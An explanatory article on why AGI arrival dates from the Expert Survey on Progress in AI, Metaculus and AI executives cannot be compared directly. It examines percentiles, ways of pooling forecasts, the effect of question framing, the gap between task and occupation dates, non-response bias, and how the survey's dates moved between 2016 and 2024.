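# Why headline AGI dates from surveys, forecasting platforms and executives are not comparable

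## What a median AGI date consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Researchers, forecasters and companies define it differently. News reports about its arrival repeatedly cite three dates. The first, about 2047, comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The second, the early 2030s, comes from Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of users and scores them for accuracy. The third, around 2027, comes from executives of AI companies.

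The earliest and latest of these dates are twenty years apart. Disagreement about AI among researchers, forecasters and executives explains only part of the gap. The dates are also answers to different questions, and each is a single number taken from a probability distribution.

### A forecast is a curve

Instead of picking a single year, a careful forecaster gives AGI some chance of arriving by 2030, a larger chance by 2040 and a larger one still by 2060. Plotted by year, these probabilities form a rising curve called her forecast distribution. The curve may level off below 100% if she thinks AGI might never come.

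To get a date from the curve, a reader picks a probability and finds the year at which the curve reaches it. The year at 10% is the 10th percentile. The year at 50% is the median, so a median of 2047 means a 50% chance that the event will have happened by 2047.

Each ESPAI respondent gave three points on a probability curve, for instance the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve that cannot always match three given points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three, and the combined result barely changed. Metaculus forecasters enter the whole distribution themselves, by placing up to five bell-shaped humps on a line of dates.

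The median is one of several ways to summarize a probability distribution as a single year, and for AGI the others can be many years away from it. Suppose a forecaster divides her probability into ten slices of 10% and places them on 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2038, 2050, 2080 and 2150. Her most likely year is 2028, which holds two slices, though she gives only a 30% chance to AGI by the end of that year. Her median is 2031, because five of the ten slices fall in that year or earlier. The average of the ten years is 2049, so three fair summaries of the same forecast span 21 years.

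The average, median and most likely year differ because the curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive centuries from now. If the forecaster moves her last slice of probability from 2150 to 2250, the average rises ten years, to 2059, but the median and the most likely year stay the same.

Real forecasts have this long tail of late dates. In February 2025, the Metaculus community forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030. Its 25th percentile was three and a half years earlier, in October 2026, and its 75th was eight years later, in April 2038. The forecast also put 1.7% of the probability after 2199, which alone adds nearly three years to the average.

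*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum post, explains that the average AGI date becomes infinite or undefined if "never" has any probability, so calculating an average requires assuming that AGI will eventually arrive. The median still exists as long as "never" gets less than half the probability. People seldom specify which measure they mean when they state a timeline. The post guesses that most mean the median, but one commenter replied that he usually thinks of the most likely year, which tends to make timelines look shorter.

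The phrase "as early as" causes a related confusion because it refers to a low point on the probability curve without saying how low. The ESPAI researchers' combined curve reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A journalist could accurately report either that researchers think machines might outperform people "as early as 2027" or that they give it even odds by 2047. The year that executives name, 2027, is the survey's 10% point. The lower figure that Metaculus shows beside its median is a 25th percentile, so "as early as" would mean a one-in-four chance there and a one-in-ten chance in the survey.

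For these reasons, Adamczewski advises against publishing the median year alone. If there is room for only one sentence, he would give the 20% and 80% points on the curve so that readers can see a range.

### What a headline leaves out

Even with the height of the curve stated, a date means little without six further facts.

- The event, in the words that the forecasters saw. Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and another about a general one, and in a 2026 copy of its question list the medians are September 2027 and November 2030. The 2047 date refers to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2116.
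- The people who answered. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents had published at one of six leading AI venues, and they were 15% of the researchers whom the survey team contacted. The roughly 1,900 people behind the Metaculus date chose the question for themselves.
- The time at which they answered. The researchers filled in their forms in October 2023. Metaculus users can revise a forecast on any day, so its date drifts.
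- The form of the question. Half of the researchers named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. The median came out 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.
- The assumptions. Respondents to the 2047 question had to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Theirs is a conditional forecast, and a war that wrecked research would fall outside it.
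- The method that turned many answers into one.

That last item, pooling, is the hardest to see from outside, and it can shift a date by decades without anyone changing their mind.

### Three forecasters and three medians

Take three people who have thought about AGI, agree on a definition and answer on the same day. Their curves pass through these points:

| Forecaster | Own median | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2045 |
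|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2030 | 70% | 77% |
| Middle | 2040 | 50% | 56% |
| Late | 2100 | 15% | 17% |

A journalist who wants the group's median date could take the middle of the three medians (2030, 2040 and 2100), which gives 2040, or average them, which gives 2057.

The remaining way to pool the forecasts is to average their probabilities for each year instead of their medians. The three chances of AGI by 2040 are 70%, 50% and 15%, which average 45%, so the group's median must be later than 2040. By 2045 the chances average exactly 50%, so the pooled median is 2045, a year that no member of the group named.

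So one group has a "median" of 2040, 2045 or 2057, and a headline could carry any of them in the same words.

Each of these methods is defensible. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) reviews them for combining epidemic forecasts, where the same choice comes up. Averaging probabilities means fixing a year and taking the mean of each person's chance for that year, along a vertical line on the graph. If F(x) is the chance by year x, the pooled curve is F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₃(x)] / 3, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool. Averaging dates means fixing a probability p and taking the mean of the years Q(p) at which each person reaches it, along a horizontal line, so Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + Q₃(p)] / 3. At p = 50%, this is the average of the individual medians, 2057.

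The two averages rest on different ideas about why people disagree. Averaging probabilities treats each forecast as a possible account of the future and keeps the disagreement in the result. Averaging dates treats each forecast as a noisy reading of one underlying distribution, so early and late opinions cancel out. Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging them horizontally, as one does with dates, gives a single bell centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with the same mean but two humps and a standard deviation of nearly 13, which makes the group look much less certain.

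Using the median instead of the mean usually gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or dates. In the toy group, the median of the three probabilities for 2040 is 50% and the median of the three dates is 2040, so both methods give 2040. The drawback is that the late forecaster's median of 2100 has no more influence than a median of 2060 would.

This matters for the well-known dates because their publishers combine forecasts in different ways. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities, while Metaculus takes a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. If the three toy forecasters were the whole sample, the survey's method would give 2045 and Metaculus's method, with equal weights, would give 2040.

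Adamczewski pooled the real survey answers by both mean and median. The median curve always started below the mean curve and later rose above it, which makes the group look more certain. His preferred version uses the median and also merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It reaches 50% in 2073, compared with 2047 for the published curve for tasks alone. Most of that difference probably comes from the merger, because the occupation answers give such late dates. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

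Epidemic researchers can test methods of combining forecasts against new case counts every week, but *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on which is best. Averaging probabilities tends to make short-term forecasts too spread out, while a version that discards some extreme values did best for longer-term COVID-19 predictions. AGI arrives once or not at all, so there are no past cases to score, and the choice of method depends on which explanation of the forecasters' disagreement is more believable. Researchers who put AGI in 2030 and those who put it in 2100 seem to have conflicting views of how the technology works, which favours a method that keeps their disagreement in the combined forecast.

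A few extreme answers can also distort an average of dates. Among researchers who named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median in Adamczewski's tables is 20 years away and the mean is 1,310 years away. For a 90% chance, the median is 50 years and the mean is about 457,000. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a handful of such answers outweighs all the others. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because every answer lies between 0% and 100%.

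Averaging probabilities can also hide large differences between low forecasts. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, almost the same, although the second pair's lower forecast is a tenth of the first's. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would give 3.2% and 1.0%. He could not use this method on the survey because many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such value pulls the whole result to that extreme.

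The well-known dates illustrate different parts of a median. The 2047 date mainly shows the effect of the event's definition and the form of the question, and its history from 2016 to 2024 shows the effect of when the question is asked. The Metaculus date shows how much depends on the written conditions for counting AGI as achieved, while surveys of other groups isolate the effect of who is asked. Executives who claim 2027 often don't state which point on the curve they mean. Press reports on the scenario *AI 2027* confuse a most likely year with a median, though its publisher, the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict a specific year. Articles and charts that average all these dates add another round of pooling.

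## The 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016, and the 2047 date comes from the October 2023 wave. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered.

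The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on AI. Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which the group offered that amount responded at a much higher rate than the group offered nothing. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. The 2047 date is therefore based on 1,714 usable answers, and the later date for the automation of every occupation is based on 774. The figure of 2,778 usually cited with these dates is the number of people who answered at least one question.

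### Every task and every occupation

The 2047 date comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which by the survey's definition arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance as a jury member, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

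This is a high bar. A system that outperformed people at 95% of tasks would not meet it, nor would one that outperformed them at every task if it cost more than their wages. But the bar is low in one respect, because no company has to put the machines to work.

The other question asked about "full automation of labor", or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines without human help can do it better than people and for less money. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that such machines "could be built" for any occupation.

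| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation (FAOL) | 2037 | 2116 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, which is odd. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI.

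### The answers before any processing

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half estimated how many years would pass before the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%, which the survey team calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half, in the fixed-years framing, gave the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The mismatch was a mistake in an earlier wave, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.

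Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers. In the table below, the number outside the brackets is the median, and the brackets show the 15th to 85th percentiles, which cover 70% of respondents.

| What respondents gave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
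| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

The answers in the table vary enormously from person to person. Answers about occupations are far more pessimistic than answers about tasks in every row that allows a comparison. Respondents asked for years also gave earlier dates than respondents asked for probabilities. The median respondent reached 50% for HLMI after 20 years in the first group and after 40 in the second.

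### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues turned these answers into a single date in three steps.

The survey team first cleaned the data. They dropped answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell over time, because the chance that an event has happened by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. When someone had typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, they converted it, so 2033 became 10.

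Next they fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and the chance that the event has happened after t years is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only makes sure that the total comes to 100%. The scale stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis, and the shape governs how slowly it gets going. For each respondent, the fitting procedure picks the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the stated and the fitted probabilities as small as possible.

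A respondent who gave the middle answers from the table in the fixed-probabilities framing would have said 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, with 10%, 50% and 88% at those years. A second respondent who gave the middle answers in the fixed-years framing would have said 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.2 and a scale of 45 years gives 13%, 27% and 50%.

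The last step is to average the curves, year by year. In 2050, 27 years after the survey, her curve is at 64% and his is at 36%. The average is 50%, so the pooled median for these two people is 2050. Grace and colleagues averaged all the respondents' curves in the same way, and the average crossed 50% after 24 years, in 2047.

A gamma curve cannot match every set of three answers, and Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The errors mostly cancel out in the average, so his exact curves barely changed the pooled date. The wording of the question and the pooling method affect the date more.

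### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues also pooled the two halves of the sample separately. The pooled forecast of the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities framing reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years after 2023, while that of the 837 people in the fixed-years framing reached it in 2057, after 34 years.

The survey assigned the forms at random, so differences between the people in each group cannot explain a gap this large. The gamma curves did not create it either. In Adamczewski's table of raw answers, the fixed-years group gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. Without any curve fitting, a straight line between those points reaches 50% at about 35 years.

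The same thing happens throughout the survey. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. One guess is that a small number feels like a modest answer, whether it is a number of years or a probability, but a small number of years makes the forecast early and a small probability makes it late. Grace and colleagues count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, because a change that should not matter moved the answer a long way.

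The 2047 date is a compromise between 2040 and 2057, the dates produced by the two forms of the question. It falls between them because the survey team split the sample evenly. If the team had used only one form, the same researchers' answers would have produced a headline date of 2040 or 2057. Nothing in the data indicates which form better captures what the researchers believe. Mixing the two is a reasonable convention, but the combined date doesn't show the 17-year difference between them.

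### Why jobs come 69 years after tasks

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger than seventeen years. It also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations but write that they do not know what accounts for it.

One possible explanation is that the gap comes entirely from framing. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event under two names, then respondents are reacting to the names. "Every task" may suggest a single, very capable machine, while "all occupations" may suggest a long list of jobs, each with some part that is hard to automate. This explanation is hard to test because it could account for a gap of any size, but the survey's results for single jobs give it some support. In the paper's chart of milestones by expected date, surgeon and AI researcher both come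 after HLMI, so respondents expected the automation of one job later than other respondents expected machines to be able to do everything.

The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption may also explain some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. The survey gave it before the HLMI question but not before the FAOL question, so respondents forecasting FAOL could allow for wars, pandemics and economic collapse, all of which would push the date back.

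A rough calculation shows how much work this explanation would have to do. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has passed 50%. Suppose that one person held both curves and thought of the two events as the same. Her overall chance of automation by 2051 cannot be lower than the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of automation without disruption:

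20% ≥ P(no disruption by 2051) × 50%

The chance of no disruption is then at most 40%, so she must think a major disruption to science by 2051 is at least 60% likely. Some researchers may think so, but it is hard to believe that the typical one does, so the clause probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The order of the questions may better explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable. They then had to name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and date that too, before dating the automation of all occupations. Someone who has just dated the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question did not have to think of the hardest task first.

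Many AI researchers seem to expect work like their own to be among the last that machines take over. The largest group of write-in answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

Question order cannot fully explain the gap, because respondents gave late dates for surgeon and AI researcher before they had to name a last job. They seem to give later dates when asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues also allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. A person might think, for example, that a surgeon's job involves more than the sum of the operations. In that case, part of the gap reflects a real belief, and 2047 and 2116 are dates for two different things.

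The survey also contains a rough cross-check. Respondents named the AI area in which they had worked longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Projecting each person's rate of progress forward in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues warn that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything, so the result only weakly supports the earlier date.

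The 2116 date is also more fragile than the 2047 date. Adamczewski calculated the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's curve, and found one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The pooled median falls between these clusters, where there are few respondents. In his rerun, the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2110, six years earlier than the published date, and does not reach 80% until 2843 because so many respondents think full automation is very remote. The HLMI answers are also widely spread, but they do not form two clusters like this.

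### What the narrow band means

The published chart of the HLMI forecast has a thin shaded band around the average curve, labeled "95% Confidence Interval". A reader could easily misread it to mean that 95% of researchers' forecasts fall inside the band, or that the true date has a 95% chance of being inside it.

The band shows how far the average curve might have moved if different researchers from the same pool had answered. Statisticians produce it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the existing answers, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average curve varies between samples. With 1,714 answers, it cannot vary much. Quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the width of such a band, even if respondents disagree as much as before. In the caption to their chart, Grace and colleagues attribute the thinner band of 2023 to the larger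 sample, not to any convergence of views.

Adamczewski drew a band that contains 95% of the individual curves, and it covers almost the entire plot. Even the middle 70% of raw answers range from a 4% to a 75% chance of HLMI within 20 years.

Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their own view of when HLMI will arrive differed from a typical colleague's. Only 10% thought it differed a lot, and 44% saw little difference.

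The band also excludes errors that a larger sample would not reduce. If all 1,714 people had answered the fixed-years form, the band would be just as narrow, but the curve inside it would cross 50% in 2057.

### One date from both questions

Adamczewski addressed the task-occupation gap with a merged curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110.

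He merged the questions by pooling both sets of answers. Fewer people had answered about occupations, so he drew repeatedly from their answers until both questions had equal weight. He also took the median of the curves, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean, and replaced the gamma fits with his exact ones.

He has "high" confidence in the new fits, "moderate" confidence in the merger and "very low" confidence in the median. Taking the median again makes the group look more certain. His curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the original HLMI curve, even though the merged pool contains more disagreement.

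So 2073 is no more the researchers' "real" forecast than 2047 is. If the questions about tasks and occupations are two wordings of one question, it makes sense to blend the answers, just as it does to blend the two framings. If they are about different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either. Weighting the two questions equally is a convention.

He argues for a merger mostly because people will repeat one number whatever the authors publish, and if there are two, they will repeat the one that suits them. He checked this on the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny and consists of academic papers, which have more room for a second date than news articles do.

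AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Adamczewski's work as an improvement on the group's own earlier analysis, and he says the group plans to use his code for future waves of the survey. He would also replace the confidence band with one that shows the middle half of respondents. In his merged pool, that half put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

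### Who answered and who did not

Critics of the survey have mainly objected that only 15% of those contacted took part, and that people with strong views about advanced AI may have been more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Most of her reply defends the survey's figures on the risk of human extinction, but several of her points apply equally to the dates.

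She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size and recruiting methods, got 4%. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have quit because the content irritated them. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything.

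A low response rate biases a date only if the people who did not respond would have given different dates. To look for signs of this, Grace and colleagues collected public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

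Of these differences, only the one for Asia is known to affect the date much. Citation count and time in the field had no significant effect on when people expected HLMI, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Researchers with Asian first degrees were also less likely to respond, so Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would find an earlier date.

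Correcting for the lower response rate among people with a first degree in Asia makes little difference. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the population is nearer 46%. Their forecasts run 11 years earlier, so raising their share by seven percentage points would move the average about nine months earlier.

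People who didn't respond may also have held different opinions from those who did, which is harder to check because nobody can look opinions up. The vague invitation reduces this risk, but it included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could find out the topic. Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have filled the sample. This is good evidence about one kind of bias, but it doesn't show how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered, and Grace lists non-response among the survey's limitations. She suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

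On the evidence so far, who took part in the survey affects the 2047 date less than how the questions were worded. The only participation bias anyone has measured shifts the date by less than a year. Asking for probabilities instead of years shifts it by 17 years, and asking about jobs instead of tasks shifts it by 69. Grace puts inconsistent answers across wordings first among the survey's weaknesses and recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

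### How HLMI becomes "AGI"

The definition that respondents read does not contain the words "artificial general intelligence" or "human-level". News stories that give 2047 as the researchers' date for AGI or human-level AI have replaced the survey's term with a more familiar one.

The paper makes it easy for a journalist who reads quickly to take 2047 as a date for AGI. Grace and colleagues introduce the HLMI and FAOL results under a heading about "human-level performance". In their discussion they compare the 2047 date with other forecasts, including the Metaculus median for the first general AI system, and describe the results as similar. They do caution that some of these forecasts concern AGI and others "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy or society on a very large scale, and that the two may not coincide.

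"Human-level" and the loose sense of AGI set a lower bar than HLMI. They suggest a machine about as good as a person, while HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who gave 2047 for HLMI would presumably have given an earlier year for a machine that was only as good as people at most things, though the survey did not include that question.

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks, including building a website that handles payments, fine-tuning a language model, folding laundry, and writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. For all but six, the pooled forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be capable of the task within ten years, by 2033. The six exceptions included installing the wiring in a house, writing a machine-learning paper that a leading conference would accept, and solving a famous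 open problem in mathematics. The same group of researchers therefore expected AI to manage most of the list within a decade and everything in 24 years, by 2047, and the press reports the second forecast as the date for AGI.

Coverage that drops the original term usually also drops two qualifications. The forecast assumes that science continues undisturbed, and it concerns "feasibility, not adoption". A headline saying that AI will take every job by 2047 turns a forecast about what machines could do into one about what employers will have done. It also applies the respondents' date for tasks to jobs. The survey's date for jobs was 2116, and that too was for feasibility.

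## The survey's dates from wave to wave, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times, so the 2047 date is one in a series. With each new wave, journalists can also report how far the date has moved since the previous wave. In the table below, each date is the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%, and the brackets show how many years away that was at the time of the survey.

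| Wave | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45) | 2136 (120) |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues. Those for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article about the newly published results. AI Impacts' own notice of the 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents but no dates. The 2042 and 2098 dates therefore rest on a journalist's reading of the results and deserve more caution than the others.

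Portfolio also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 wave. Grace and colleagues at one point describe the date forecast in 2022 as 37 years away, or 2059, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The two sources agree for 2016 and 2023.

That agreement is useful because a switch to Adamczewski's method for the 2024 wave could have looked like a change of opinion. Portfolio still lists tasks and occupations separately and repeats the old dates for 2016 and 2023, so the four HLMI dates seem to come from the same kind of calculation.

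### What a 13-year shift claims

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. VentureBeat described the HLMI change as "a jump forward of 13 years", and AI Impacts announced that the expected time to human-level performance had "dropped 1-5 decades". Readers could easily conclude from these descriptions that researchers' timelines shortened by 13 years.

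The survey draws a new sample for each wave and does not track respondents between waves, so it cannot show that people who expected HLMI by 2060 revised their forecasts to 2047, which is the literal meaning of that sentence. Two groups of researchers answered about fourteen months apart, and the second group's average curve reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than the first group's.

A date can fall this way even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 45% of a field is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2040 and the rest are sure it will not arrive before 2080. The pooled forecast for the whole field then reaches 50% in 2080 or later. If a second survey happens to draw 55% of its respondents from the first group, the pooled date drops to 2040 or earlier.

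The most obvious change in the sample was the number of venues. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents almost quadrupled. The new venues are unlikely to explain the earlier HLMI date, because Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

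Even when the venues stay the same, the pool of people also changes, because each wave invites researchers who published in the year before. But time in the field had no significant effect on the HLMI date in 2023, so an influx of younger researchers would not have lowered it much.

In each of the first three waves, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with one from North America. But on the 2023 figures, even a change from a sample with no Asian graduates to one made up entirely of them would account for only 11 of the 13 years.

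Some of the other answers suggest that the 2022 and 2023 samples were made up of similar kinds of people. In both years, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. A 2023 sample with many new enthusiasts would probably have given higher numbers.

Grace and colleagues also checked whether the difference could be due to chance, using Yuen's test. It compares the averages of two groups after discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each, so a few people who answer "never" cannot decide the result. If the two samples had come from populations with the same views, a difference at least this large would have turned up about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI (p = 0.0001) and once in 200 for FAOL (p = 0.0052).

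The reported test covers only the respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. This may be because they state the year of a 50% chance directly, but the test leaves out the half of the sample that gives later dates. A low p-value also rules out only chance in sampling, so it cannot show whether people in the field changed their minds or the field's membership changed.

The other half of the sample, which was given the fixed-years form, allows a rougher check. Its 2023 forecast was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. The fixed-years form produced later dates in both surveys, so this comparison is biased against finding a shift to earlier dates. But the gap is only three years, and one of those is the year that passed between the surveys.

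AI Impacts writes that the process of finding and contacting people has varied in many small ways between waves, and that it has experimented with the size of the payment. The possible effect of these changes has not been measured, but it would be surprising if they moved the date by a decade. Most of the 13 years is probably a real change of opinion among researchers who publish at these venues, who had an obvious reason to reconsider because ChatGPT launched between the two surveys. AI Impacts would have to survey the same people twice to confirm this directly.

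There is much less evidence for the further five-year shift between 2023 and 2024. The team used the same six venues and sent invitations to 19,874 addresses. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people answered, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Portfolio does not give separate results for the two forms of the question, so readers cannot repeat the check that the 13-year shift passed.

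The 2024 wave also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, according to the researchers who ran it, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws. The population sampled can therefore change even if the list of venues stays the same. If people at those companies expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, their under-representation makes the 2042 date too late.

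### Forecasts that moved less, or moved later

The year in which the HLMI curve reaches 50% moved by 13 years, but the year in which it reaches 10% moved by only two, from 2029 to 2027.

The dates for specific tasks moved even less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys included the same 32 questions about tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. The date by which the pooled forecast gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier, but shifts varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years.

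The changes since 2016 look even less like a general shortening. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 wave, 15 had later dates. The dates for all four occupations in the survey moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but those for surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver were still later than in 2016, and only the date for AI researcher was earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier.

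Some task dates may have moved later because the survey kept all the 2016 tasks in later waves, even those that AI might already have mastered. Suppose that researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021. A respondent in 2023 who believes that AI still cannot do it has to name a later year, so the date can hardly move earlier. The later date would show that the 2016 group was too optimistic about the task or that the 2023 group applied a stricter standard, but it would be weak evidence of when either group expects HLMI.

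The FAOL date is weak evidence for either side, because its curve is so flat that a few percentage points of probability can move it by decades. The FAOL samples were also small. If the same share of respondents got that question in the earlier waves as in 2023, about 100 people answered it in 2016 and about 200 in 2022. The 28-year shift later and the 48-year shift earlier may both reflect modest changes in beliefs.

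The raw answers changed less between waves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, reports medians of 50, 100 and 200 years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. The table below converts these to calendar years and compares them with the 2023 medians for the same form of the question.

| Chance of FAOL | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2023 | Change in date |
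|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2066 | 2063 | 3 years earlier |
| 50% | 2116 | 2093 | 23 years earlier |
| 90% | 2216 | 2123 | 93 years earlier |

The early end of the forecast hardly moved, while the late end moved almost a century earlier. Similarly, between 2022 and 2023, the 10% date for HLMI moved two years earlier and the 50% date 13 years earlier. The shifts for HLMI and FAOL look more alike as shares of the remaining wait. Between those two waves, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, both by roughly a third. The 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for FAOL may therefore reflect about the same change in outlook.

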